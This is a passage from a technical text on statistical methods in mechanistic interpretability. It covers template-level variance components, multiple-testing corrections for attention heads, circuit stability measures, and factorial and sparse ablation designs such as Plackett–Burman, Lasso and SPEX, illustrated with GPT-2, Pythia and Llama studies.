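This gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 576 configurations. The table shows shares of the variance in accuracy, with the best level of each factor in brackets. The pooled column covers only directions fitted on data from the benchmark used for testing.

| Factor or interaction | Benchmarks pooled | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction method | 7% | 14% (mean difference) | 3% (mean difference) |
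| Read-out location | under 1% | 20% (average) | 6% (last token) |
| Fitting framing | under 1% | 5% (concept) | 1% (function) |
| Testing framing | 7% | under 1% | 20% (neutral) |
| Model | 14% | 11% (models agree) | 51% (Qwen) |
| Fitting × testing framing | 15% | 26% | 7% |

Only the advantage of mean difference over PCA held on both benchmarks. The best framing, the best read-out location and the importance of the model differed between the two.

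Read-out location had opposite effects on the two benchmarks, so it seems irrelevant in the pooled analysis. With mean difference and neutral framings, averaging over the response gave 71% to 77% accuracy on BigCodeBench, compared with 48% to 54% for the last token. On HumanEval, averaging gave 50% to 64%, compared with 65% to 75% for the last token. This crossover interaction between location and benchmark accounted for 12% of the pooled variance. The main effect of benchmark accounted for less than 1%, but all the terms that include benchmark added up to about 47%.

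The pooled analysis has 63 terms, one for every main effect and interaction, and their shares add up to 100%. That leaves no separate estimate of error, so some of the smaller shares could be noise. Accuracy often varied by five points or more between folds of the data.

Ribeiro and colleagues found that the source of the fitting data accounted for 75% of the variance on BigCodeBench, compared with 16% for construction choices and 9% for the model. On HumanEval, the shares were 18%, 42% and 40%, respectively. Average accuracy on BigCodeBench was 52% with its own fitting data, 35% with another benchmark's data and 22% with synthetic tasks.

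Ribeiro and colleagues then tried to remove confounds from the fitting data. A model's failed attempt usually differs from the reference solution in style and algorithm as well as correctness, so they made incorrect programs by introducing a single fault into each correct one. On BigCodeBench, the direction fitted on these pairs distinguished correct from faulty programs in new pairs with 83.3% accuracy. But its accuracy at selecting the correct program from the benchmark's four candidates was only 19.6%, compared with 56.7% for directions fitted on ordinary failed attempts. On HumanEval, selection accuracy fell much less, from 52.8% to 47.6%.

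Using BigCodeBench data to choose the layer raised the result from 19.6% to 32.9%, so a poor choice of layer explains part of the failure. Adding rewritten versions of the faulty programs, with different variable names and structure, didn't help. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that distinguishing a program from a damaged copy is a different task from judging independent attempts. Holding everything but the fault constant removed the confounds, but also the variation between programs that was present when the direction was later applied.

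## Prompts and templates as sources of error

In a field trial, two plots with the same treatment give different yields, and the experimenter judges each treatment effect against this variation, called error. A trained network has no such error, since repeating a run gives the same score except for rounding. Significance tests and confidence intervals might therefore seem pointless in interpretability.

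Statisticians working on computer simulations met the same objection. In 1989 Jerome Sacks and colleagues noted that deterministic code has no random error, so repeating a run adds no information and the usual standard errors have no obvious meaning. They used a statistical model anyway, because someone who has run the code on some inputs is still uncertain about its output on the others.

Claims about networks usually extend beyond the tested inputs. For example, the claim "Head 9.9 moves names in IOI sentences" is meant to cover more than the 1,000 sentences in one experiment. A researcher could have used different prompts, templates or corrupted prompts, and the developers could have trained the model from a different *random seed*, which sets the starting weights and often the order of the data. Each of these choices can change the result, so each is a source of error for the general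 claim.

### Fixed and random factors

A factor is *fixed* if the claim concerns only the levels in the experiment. It is *random* if those levels are a sample from a larger set that the claim is about. Whether a head is intact or ablated is a fixed factor. Eight templates are a fixed factor if the claim is about those eight sentences, and a random factor if it is about IOI sentences in general.

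In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized language researchers for treating their participants as a sample but not their words. They would compare, say, reading times for a few nouns and a few verbs, and then draw conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. A few unusually easy nouns could produce a significant difference that other nouns would not reproduce, however many people took part. Clark called this mistake the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, tests that ignore one source of sampling give at least ten times the intended rate of false positives.

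### A thousand prompts from eight templates

Suppose a researcher ablates a head and records the loss in logit difference on 1,000 prompts, 125 from each of eight templates. The average loss differs between templates with a variance of 0.09. Within a template, the loss differs between prompts with a variance of 0.25. These two numbers are *variance components*. The standard error of the overall average is

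√(0.09/8 + 0.25/1000) ≈ 0.107

A researcher who treated the 1,000 prompts as independent would instead calculate

√((0.09 + 0.25)/1000) ≈ 0.018

The 1,000 prompts provide only about as much information as 30 independent ones. If the head's average loss over all possible templates were zero, a test at the 5% level using the smaller standard error would still give a significant result about 74% of the time.

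More prompts from the same templates hardly help.

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 125 | 1,000 | 0.107 |
| 8 | 12,500 | 100,000 | 0.106 |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.058 |

A hundred prompts from a hundred templates give a more precise answer than 100,000 prompts from eight.

The simplest correct analysis averages the loss within each template and treats the eight averages as the data. The 95% confidence interval is then about ±0.25, because the researcher must also estimate the variance between templates from only eight values. If the claim covers only these eight templates, the variance between templates does not contribute to the standard error, which is √(0.25/1000), or 0.016.

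Wang and colleagues' IOI prompts came from 15 templates, so for claims about IOI sentences in general, the sample size is closer to 15 than to 100,000. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues in which different IOI templates led to systematically different circuits in GPT-2 small and two other models. Kadu and colleagues' replication of the transport contrast handled template variation well by using new templates and judging the result separately in each.

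### The same prompts in every condition

Some prompts are easier than others whatever the researcher does to the model. Running every condition on the same prompts removes this variation from the comparison. Suppose that, within a template, the intact and ablated logit differences each have a variance of 4 across prompts, while the change from intact to ablated has a variance of 0.25. With separate prompts for the two conditions, the variance per prompt would be 4 + 4 = 8, and the researcher would need 32 times as many prompts in each condition for the same precision.

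Pairing, which uses every prompt in both conditions, does not remove differences in the ablation's effect between templates. The template component of 0.09 is the variance of this interaction between ablation and template, and only adding templates can reduce its contribution to the standard error.

### Why interactions need larger samples

The statistician Andrew Gelman has a rule of thumb that interactions need 16 times the sample of main effects. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derives it for an experiment with N people divided equally among the four cells of a two-by-two design. If the standard deviation within a cell is σ, then

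- standard error of a main effect = 2σ/√N
- standard error of the interaction = 4σ/√N

The main effect compares two averages of N/2 people each, while the interaction combines four averages of N/4, which doubles its standard error. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, its ratio of size to standard error is four times smaller. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of N, matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

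An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting such a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. The statistically significant estimates of the interaction would also average more than three times its true size.

The factor of 16 holds only if the interaction is half the main effect. It falls to 4 if the two are equal, and to 1 if the interaction is twice the main effect, as it is for two perfectly redundant heads. In Gong and colleagues' ablations of GPT-2 small, the Name Movers had a main effect of 0.64 and an interaction with the backup heads of 0.72, which gives a factor of about 3.

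Patching experiments can estimate the interaction even more precisely, because every prompt can be used in all four cells, as in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment on the IOI circuit and the other 118 heads. But if the interaction differs between templates, the precision again depends on the number of templates, and writing a template takes more effort than running a prompt.

### Testing 144 heads at once

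If a researcher tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at the 5% level, about seven will appear significant even if none has any effect. Testing all 10,296 pairs for interactions would produce about 515 false positives.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, which limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. For 144 heads the level becomes 0.00035. With a large sample of independent prompts, a head's average effect must then be 3.6 standard errors from zero instead of 2.0, or 4.6 when testing all the pairs. These thresholds are easy to reach if prompts are the only source of error. With eight template averages, however, the threshold for 144 heads rises from 2.4 standard errors to more than 6.

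The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It limits the expected proportion of false positives among the results reported as significant. This suits a search for candidate heads, where a few false positives do little harm.

The heads with the largest measured effects tend to be those whose errors happened to be positive, so their true effects are usually smaller than measured. Neither correction removes this bias, but measuring the selected heads again on new templates does.

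### Hypothesis tests for whole circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a good circuit into three tests.

- *Equivalence.* The circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
- *Independence.* After an ablation of the circuit, the rest of the model's scores should have no statistical relationship with the full model's scores.
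- *Minimality.* Every edge in the circuit should matter more than an irrelevant edge. To find out how much irrelevant edges matter, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and then removed edges from those paths. They applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested.

They applied the tests to six published circuits. The two circuits in compiled Tracr models passed everything.

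| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (small transformer) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (small transformer) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit that fails a test can still be useful. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit, and about half from the greater-than circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

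Passing the equivalence and independence tests is harder to interpret. Their null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes whenever the data are too weak to show otherwise. Using fewer prompts would make passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a flawed circuit would pass.

They also found that ablating the whole model with activations from corrupted prompts did less damage than ablating only the IOI circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found the same pattern when they ablated all 144 heads. The pattern disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zero ablation, so it depends on the replacement values.

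### How much patching scores and circuits vary

Shi and colleagues tested circuits that other researchers had already chosen. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, asked how much the choice of circuit would vary with the data. They first calculated exact patching scores for every edge of GPT-2 small on IOI and greater-than prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was typically about half the mean. For attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

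An average can still be reliable with that much variation between prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the standard error to 5% of the mean. The selection step is a bigger problem, because a tiny change in an edge's average can move it from just above the cut-off to below it.

Méloux and colleagues compared circuits using the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two 100-edge circuits with an index of 0.56 share 72 edges. The team found circuits with an integrated-gradients version of attribution patching and varied the data in three ways. They made 100 new data sets by drawing prompts from the original set with replacement (a *bootstrap*), generated new data, and paraphrased the prompts. The average index was 0.56 for the bootstrap, 0.79 for new data and 0.80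 for paraphrases. The table gives some of the individual results.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | New data | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, subject-verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| GPT-2 small, subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |

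The bootstrap gave the least stable circuits, which is odd because it should disturb the averages about as much as drawing a new data set of the same size. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new data. Such a large gap suggests that the experiments differed in more than prompt sampling.

Changing the method could matter more than changing the data. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, one change of settings produced a circuit for the greater-than task that overlapped the median circuit by only 0.09. But some of these comparisons involve poor circuits. The IOI circuits in that model had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Since none of the methods found a working circuit there, it isn't surprising that their results differ.

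The methods still agreed on excluding nearly all of the network, though they agreed on only a few of the edges to keep. Across 330 greater-than circuits found with different settings in GPT-2 small, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared at all, and only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of the eight model-task combinations in their bootstrap results, GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, reaches 0.8.

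### Different circuits, similar behaviour

An unstable list of edges could mean that the model uses several mechanisms, or that the search can return several descriptions of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested these explanations with a copying task. After a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model has to predict D. The team divided words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a control condition with words from all four. For each condition in each of five Pythia models, they extracted three circuits, each from a new sample of words, for a total of 75.

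Circuits from different bands differed in many edges. This is evidence of separate mechanisms for rare and common words only if these circuits differ more than circuits from repeated extractions within the same band do. For edges that appeared in only one condition, the last column of the table gives the accuracy gain they produced in the other conditions, as a percentage of the gain in their own.

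| Pythia model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain in other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

Circuits extracted repeatedly from one band differ nearly as much as circuits extracted from different bands. The remaining gap of 0.01 to 0.03 is statistically significant in every model but has little functional importance. In models above 70M parameters, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

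A negative result of this kind needs evidence that the test could have found a difference. The team therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules that used different components, and their procedure detected the difference. In a power analysis, they also found that the smallest same-band advantage the test had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model.

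The circuits are not fully interchangeable. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands scored 92% on high-frequency words, while circuits from the two higher-frequency bands scored 72% on low-frequency words. The team attributes this gap to the low-frequency circuits being larger and containing most of the high-frequency circuits' edges. In a second experiment, on subject-verb agreement, the low-frequency circuits weren't systematically larger, and the high-frequency circuits transferred better in four of the five models.

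### A significant interaction at every checkpoint

With enough data, even a tiny interaction becomes statistically significant, so a p-value doesn't show how much an interaction matters. An example comes from *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, in which Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) asked whether a language model stores a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" once and uses it for every kind of question.

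They tested 230 facts in OLMo-3-7B at 105 points during training. The six tasks included completing a sentence, answering an open question, choosing from several answers and judging whether a statement is true. Each combination of fact and task had ten wordings, which served as replications. The outcome was the log-probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing:

y = μ + fact effect + task effect + interaction + noise

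Elhelo and colleagues argue that the interaction would be zero if retrieving a fact did not depend on the task. The test rejected a zero interaction at every checkpoint, with p-values of practically zero. The shares of variance changed a great deal.

| Checkpoint | Task | Fact | Interaction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| End of main pretraining | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
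| After midtraining | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| After long-context training (final base model) | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Final model | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The p-value would look the same in every row, although the interaction's share rises from 0.04 to 0.23. Noise accounts for little of this rise, since with no true interaction the share would be about 0.02 at the end of main pretraining and 0.03 in the final model.

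The interaction's share grew partly because the task effect shrank, which raised every other share. Early in training, the model could do some tasks much better than others, so the task effect took up most of the variance. But the interaction shrank relative to the fact effect, from about equal at the end of main pretraining to two thirds as large in the final model. The tests after fine-tuning left out sentence completion, so the last two rows cover five tasks instead of six.

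The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. Without the adjustment for guessing, its share in the final model is 0.41. Some of the interaction could come from a ceiling effect, since a well-learned fact may have a probability near 1 in every task while a less familiar fact does not.

For a given task, all the facts of one type, such as capitals, share the same ten wordings, so the wordings are not fully independent replications. This is a small version of Clark's problem. It probably doesn't change the conclusion that an interaction exists, because the interaction's variance per degree of freedom is three to seven times that of the noise.

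Elhelo and colleagues also looked for the interaction inside other models. For each fact and task, they searched for a small set of heads and neurons whose ablation would impair performance only on that combination. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, ablating these sets reduced accuracy by 29% to 89% on the intended task, and by at most 8% on the same fact in other tasks or other facts in the same task. The search selected for this pattern, but the team measured the results on wordings not used in the search. This shows that the model has some parts specific to a fact and a task, but the tasks may still share some stored information.

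### From one model to others

GPT-2 small is the product of a single training run, so a study of it has a sample size of one for any claim about "transformers trained like GPT-2 small". Testing more prompts cannot show how much the results would vary with the random seed.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers also lack a clear idea of what should carry over from one model to another. "Head 9.9 is a Name Mover" cannot generalise as it stands, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott suggests five ways in which components of different models could correspond:

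- they perform the same function
- they occupy similar positions, such as the middle layers
- they appear at a similar stage of training
- they have similar relationships with other components
- they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations

Trott tested two of these on heads that attend to the preceding token, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia models. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in every run, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve for all the models and seeds explained 95% of the variance in how strongly the best such head attended to the preceding token. Their location generalised less well across seeds than their timing did. In the smallest model, for example, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's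 predictions.

Pooling results from several models can also produce a misleading correlation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the correlation between circuit size and the share of edges common to all conditions was 0.96 across the pooled results, but averaged 0.01 within individual models. The pooled correlation arose only because the models differed in both circuit size and the share of common edges. Including the model as a factor in the analysis prevents this error.

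Treating the model as a random factor is harder to justify. Seeds of one Pythia model are a sample from a well-defined set of possible training runs, but publicly available models, as Trott points out, are not a random sample of anything, because companies and research groups build them for their own purposes. A result that holds in GPT-2, Llama and Qwen is stronger than a result from one of them, but we can't use a standard error calculated from those three to estimate how likely it is to hold in a fourth.

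## Experiments on many components at once

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of components. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and 2^144 combinations in all. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples. In *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), testing an ablated version of that model on 120 multiple-choice questions took about 1.7 seconds on one GPU. At that speed, testing every pair would take ten days and testing every triple nearly ten years.

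Smaller experiments save runs by assuming that certain effects are negligible. The choice of effects determines what each experiment can miss.

### Groups of heads as factors

A researcher can ablate heads in groups and treat each group as one factor. The seven groups of the IOI circuit have 2^7 = 128 combinations. Merging the Previous Token, Duplicate Token and Induction heads, which all help detect the repeated name, leaves five groups and 32 combinations. Those 32 runs determine the mean, the five main effects, the ten two-way interactions and the 16 higher-order interactions.

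A group's effect can hide differences among its members. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements, backup heads 9.7 and 11.2 have nearly equal and opposite effects. If these effects add, a group of the two heads would seem to have almost no effect. Grouping all eight backup heads would likewise give a single interaction with the Name Movers, even though the heads respond unequally. Ablating the Name Movers raises the eight heads' separate effects by a total of 1.06 logits, and heads 10.2 and 11.2 account for 0.86 of that.

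Grouping also requires some idea of which heads belong together. Wang and colleagues worked this out by hand for the IOI circuit, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest looking for ways to automate it. Without this knowledge, a researcher could ablate half of the heads at a time and keep splitting any half that has an effect. Eight rounds are enough to isolate one important head among 144, but this search would discard a group of heads whose effects cancel out.

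### An eight-run experiment on four groups

A full factorial experiment on four groups, A, B, C and D, takes 16 runs. A *fractional factorial* design uses a selected subset of those runs. Let +1 stand for an intact group and −1 for an ablated one. The researcher runs all eight combinations of A, B and C, and sets D to their product, ABC, in each run. The scores below come from an invented model in which A and B are redundant (3 points if either is intact), C adds 1 point and D does nothing.

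| Run | A | B | C | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | 0 |
| 2 | + | − | − | + | 3 |
| 3 | − | + | − | + | 3 |
| 4 | + | + | − | − | 3 |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | 1 |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | 4 |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | 4 |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | 4 |

The main effect of A is the average score with A intact minus the average with A ablated, or 3.5 − 2 = 1.5. The same calculation gives 1.5 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D. Ablating one group at a time would have shown no effect for A or B.

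To estimate the interaction of A and B, the researcher compares the mean of the four runs in which both groups are in the same state with the mean of the four in which they differ. The difference is 2 − 3.5 = −1.5, which is half of I, by the textbook convention. But C and D are in the same state in exactly the runs where A and B are, so −1.5 is the sum of the AB and CD interactions.

The full list of confounded effects follows from D = ABC. Multiplying both sides by D gives ABCD = +1 in every run, because D × D is always 1. Multiplying any effect by ABCD and cancelling repeated letters then gives its alias:

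- AB with CD, AC with BD, and AD with BC
- A with BCD, B with ACD, C with ABD, and D with ABC
- the mean with ABCD

One extra run can show whether A and B interact or C and D do. Ablating only A gives a score of 4 if A and B interact, and 2.5 if C and D do. Even without that run, most analysts would attribute the interaction to A and B, because D has no main effect.

### Resolution and screening designs

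Statisticians use *resolution* to describe how badly a fractional design mixes effects. Resolution is the number of letters in the shortest product that stays constant across all the runs. In the example, that product is ABCD, so the resolution is four, usually written IV.

| Resolution | Example | Which effects the design mixes |
|---|---|---|
| III | Seven groups in 8 runs | Main effects with two-way interactions |
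| IV | Four groups in 8 runs | Main effects with three-way interactions, and two-way interactions with each other |
| V | Five groups in 16 runs | Two-way interactions with three-way interactions, and main effects with four-way interactions |

A researcher could test the five IOI groups in 16 runs instead of 32 if interactions among three or more groups are negligible. The seven original groups would fit into eight runs, but the estimate of each main effect would then include three two-way interactions.

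*Screening designs* are for experiments with many factors, only a few of which are likely to matter. In 1946 Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published designs that estimate the main effects of up to N − 1 factors in N runs, where N is a multiple of four. Testing GPT-2 small's 144 heads this way would take 148 runs, compared with 145 for single knockouts. But each head would be intact in half of the runs and knocked out in the rest, so its main effect would be averaged over many states of the other heads. This can reveal redundant heads that single knockouts miss.

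Plackett and Burman's designs have resolution III. In their 12-run design for 11 factors, each estimated main effect includes plus or minus a third of each of the 45 two-way interactions among the other ten factors. Several modest interactions could therefore make a main effect appear where there is none, or hide a real one. Repeating the experiment with every level reversed separates the main effects from the two-way interactions but doubles the number of runs.

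A transformer with half of its heads missing may fail completely at the task, and then every run gives about the same low score.

### Regression on random ablations

Random designs avoid this by ablating fewer components in each run. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, ablate many random sets of components, each a fixed fraction of the total, and record the score each time. They then fit a linear regression to the results:

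score ≈ b + sum of wi over the components left intact

The coefficient wi estimates component i's contribution. Shah and colleagues' method, *component attribution*, fits a separate regression for each prompt or image, so it doesn't require averaging over prompts.

The components were small parts of the weights, such as single convolution filters in the ResNet image classifiers. The regression was tested by using it to predict the scores for new random sets of components. Each score was the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer.

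| Model and data | Components | Ablations used for fitting | Share ablated | Correlation with actual scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 | 200,000 | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes/no questions | 55,552 | 100,000 | 2.5% | 0.66 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 | 100,000 | 5% | 0.65 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 10% | 0.74 |

The squared correlation is the share of variance that the additive prediction explains, about 72% for GPT-2. The rest is due to interactions and estimation error, which could be substantial for GPT-2 because it had only about three runs per coefficient. The ResNet-18 regression had about 22 runs per coefficient, so interactions probably account for most of the 45% of variance that it does not explain.

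A comparison with single knockouts gives clearer evidence of interactions. Shah and colleagues also predicted the score after each joint ablation by adding up the measured effects of removing the same components one at a time. If the effects were additive, these predictions would be perfect, apart from rounding. In ResNet-50 their correlation with the actual scores was 0.34, about half the regression's correlation. The regression's prediction is also a sum, but its coefficients describe what a component contributes when other components are also missing.

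Strong interactions between particular components can go undetected even when the correlation is high, because a small random ablation seldom removes both members of a pair. At an ablation rate of 2.5%, both members of a given pair are absent from about 125 of 200,000 runs. If a researcher ablates each head of the redundant pair independently with probability p, the regression estimates a loss of 3p points from removing one head. That is 0.075 points at an ablation rate of 2.5%, 0.3 at 10% and 1.5 at 50%. The low rate keeps the model working, but the results resemble those of single knockouts.

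Interaction terms can be added to the regression as products:

score ≈ b + sum of wi + sum of wij over the pairs in which both components are intact

For 144 heads, a model with an intercept, a main effect for each head and an interaction for each pair of heads has 10,441 coefficients, so the experiment needs at least that many runs unless most of the coefficients are zero. Shah and colleagues used only a linear model and left nonlinear ones, such as decision trees, to future work.

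### Fewer runs than heads

If most coefficients are close to zero, a researcher doesn't need a run for each of them. The *Lasso* is a regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients, which sets most of them to zero. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* to look for the heads that matter most to a task. They ablated heads at random but balanced the design so that each head was ablated in about the same number of runs.

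They compared their method with two searches of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads. The single-knockout search tests each head once and takes the five most important. The greedy search removes the most important head, retests the rest without it, and repeats until it has removed five. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when they ablated the five chosen heads, with the number of runs in brackets.

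| Task | Greedy search | Single knockouts | Balanced random ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 55.4 (5,120) | 47.9 (1,024) | 48.4 (100) |
| Writing Python | 20.0 (5,120) | 17.0 (1,024) | 16.0 (200) |
| Swearing | 87.5 (5,120) | 59.9 (1,024) | 85.4 (200) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 (5,120) | 43.4 (1,024) | 34.5 (100) |

For swearing, the random ablations found heads almost as damaging to remove as those the greedy search found, but for rhyming they did worse than single knockouts. The gap between the greedy search and single knockouts suggests that some heads become important only after others are removed. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap on two tests of gender bias, which widened in larger models.

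Bair and colleagues assume that effects are approximately additive and treat interactions as noise. They cite the method's success as support for this assumption, but the results show only that it finds damaging heads. The lists of heads it produces are not very stable. With 100 runs on the mathematics task, the method recovered on average half of the top two heads identified by single knockouts and a fifth of the top ten. With 300 runs, these shares rose to two thirds and about a quarter.

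Two heads, 16.21 and 15.13, account for most of the drop in mathematics performance. Removing only these two lowers the score by 35 points. An earlier study found that one attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second, so here the result of the statistical search agrees with evidence about mechanism.

Heads that affect every task cause problems for any random design. Ablating head 1.29 lowers the model's average mathematics accuracy by 81 points, which leaves at most 19 points for any other head to influence. A run without head 1.29 therefore provides little information about the other heads. Bair and colleagues filter out such heads and study them separately.

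### Searching for the interactions themselves

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, look for interactions without listing all the candidates in advance. They write the score as a *Fourier expansion* over patterns of intact and removed parts:

score = sum of F(T) × sign(T) over every set of parts T

The sign is +1 if an even number of the components in T are intact and −1 if an odd number are. This is the factorial model in another notation. For two components, F of the empty set is the mean score, F(A) is minus half of A's main effect, and F(AB) is I/4. The redundant pair has coefficients of 2.25, −0.75, −0.75 and −0.75.

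SPEX (Spectral Explainer) deliberately uses aliasing. Its runs mix the coefficients into a few hundred sums. If only a few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain just one large coefficient. To identify it, SPEX repeats the runs with selected parts switched to the opposite state, which reverses the signs of only some coefficients. In the eight-run example, switching D in every run would leave the contrast at −1.5 if A and B interact, but change it to +1.5 if C and D do. SPEX chooses the switches using an error-correcting code, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the interaction even when the scores are noisy.

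Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on words and sentences in prompts, not on attention heads. In "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, methods that score each word separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, whereas SPEX identifies the double negative as an interaction. On long inputs, it predicted the effects of removing random parts up to 20% better than methods that ignore interactions. For an input with 100 parts, it needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five parts, compared with about 75 million possible five-way combinations. Kang and colleagues warn that it can fail if the important interactions aren't sparse.

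Butler and colleagues developed a successor, ProxySPEX, that needs about a tenth as many runs. It trains a set of decision trees to predict the scores from which parts are intact, then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients. Decision trees learn an interaction most easily if some of its parts matter on their own. In tests on text and images, ProxySPEX predicted scores roughly 15% to 25% better than the Lasso. Its advantage grew with more runs while the Lasso levelled off, as we would expect if the Lasso's remaining error came from interactions.

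Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads. They took three layers of Llama-3.1-8B at a time, 96 heads in all, and measured accuracy on history questions with 5,000 random subsets of the heads intact. This took about two and a half hours. They then used the fitted model to choose which heads to keep. On new questions, keeping these heads gave higher accuracy than keeping the heads chosen by the Lasso or the best of 5,000 random subsets. This held in early, middle and late layers.

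Interactions accounted for more of the variance in later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. When Butler and colleagues removed heads from a layer, they scaled up the layer's remaining output to compensate, so removing one head changed the contribution of all the others in that layer. This scaling could account for some of the same-layer interactions, but it doesn't explain why they were larger in later layers.

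Bair and colleagues compared the two approaches on mathematics. Ablating the five heads that ProxySPEX selected after 500 runs lowered accuracy by 41.9 points, compared with 41.1 for their own method after 300 runs. ProxySPEX had a tenth of its original number of runs, but it searched only three layers, which included both of the important heads. Results also varied more between experiments than between methods. In another test, Bair and colleagues' method lowered accuracy by an average of 52.4 points with 300 runs. The comparison suggests that finding a few heads whose removal damages accuracy doesn't require estimating interactions, but it doesn't show that the interactions are small.

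### Three assumptions and redundant heads

The designs rely on three assumptions in different combinations:

- *Sparsity*: only a few effects are large.
- *Hierarchy*: main effects and two-way interactions matter more than interactions of higher order.
- *Heredity*: an interaction is unlikely to be large unless its parts also have effects of their own. Butler and colleagues call this property hierarchy.

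Experiments on inputs give some evidence for all three. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce a model's outputs closely for every combination of masked parts. Butler and colleagues tested heredity by taking the sets of parts with the largest Fourier coefficients and removing one part from each set. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest. That figure overstates the evidence because it includes sets with only one part. Removing that part leaves the empty set, which nearly always passes the test.

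Whether heredity holds depends on how the experiment measures effects. For a pair of redundant heads, heredity fails for effects measured by single knockouts but holds for main effects. The reverse is true for an XOR rule.

Screening by single knockouts or by average effects can miss real backup heads. A search based on single knockouts could easily discard head 10.2, whose effect is only 0.05 logits with the Name Movers intact but averages 0.18 over the two states of the Name Movers. A single knockout would detect head 11.2, but a search based on average effects could miss it, because its effect changes sign without the Name Movers and averages only −0.06.

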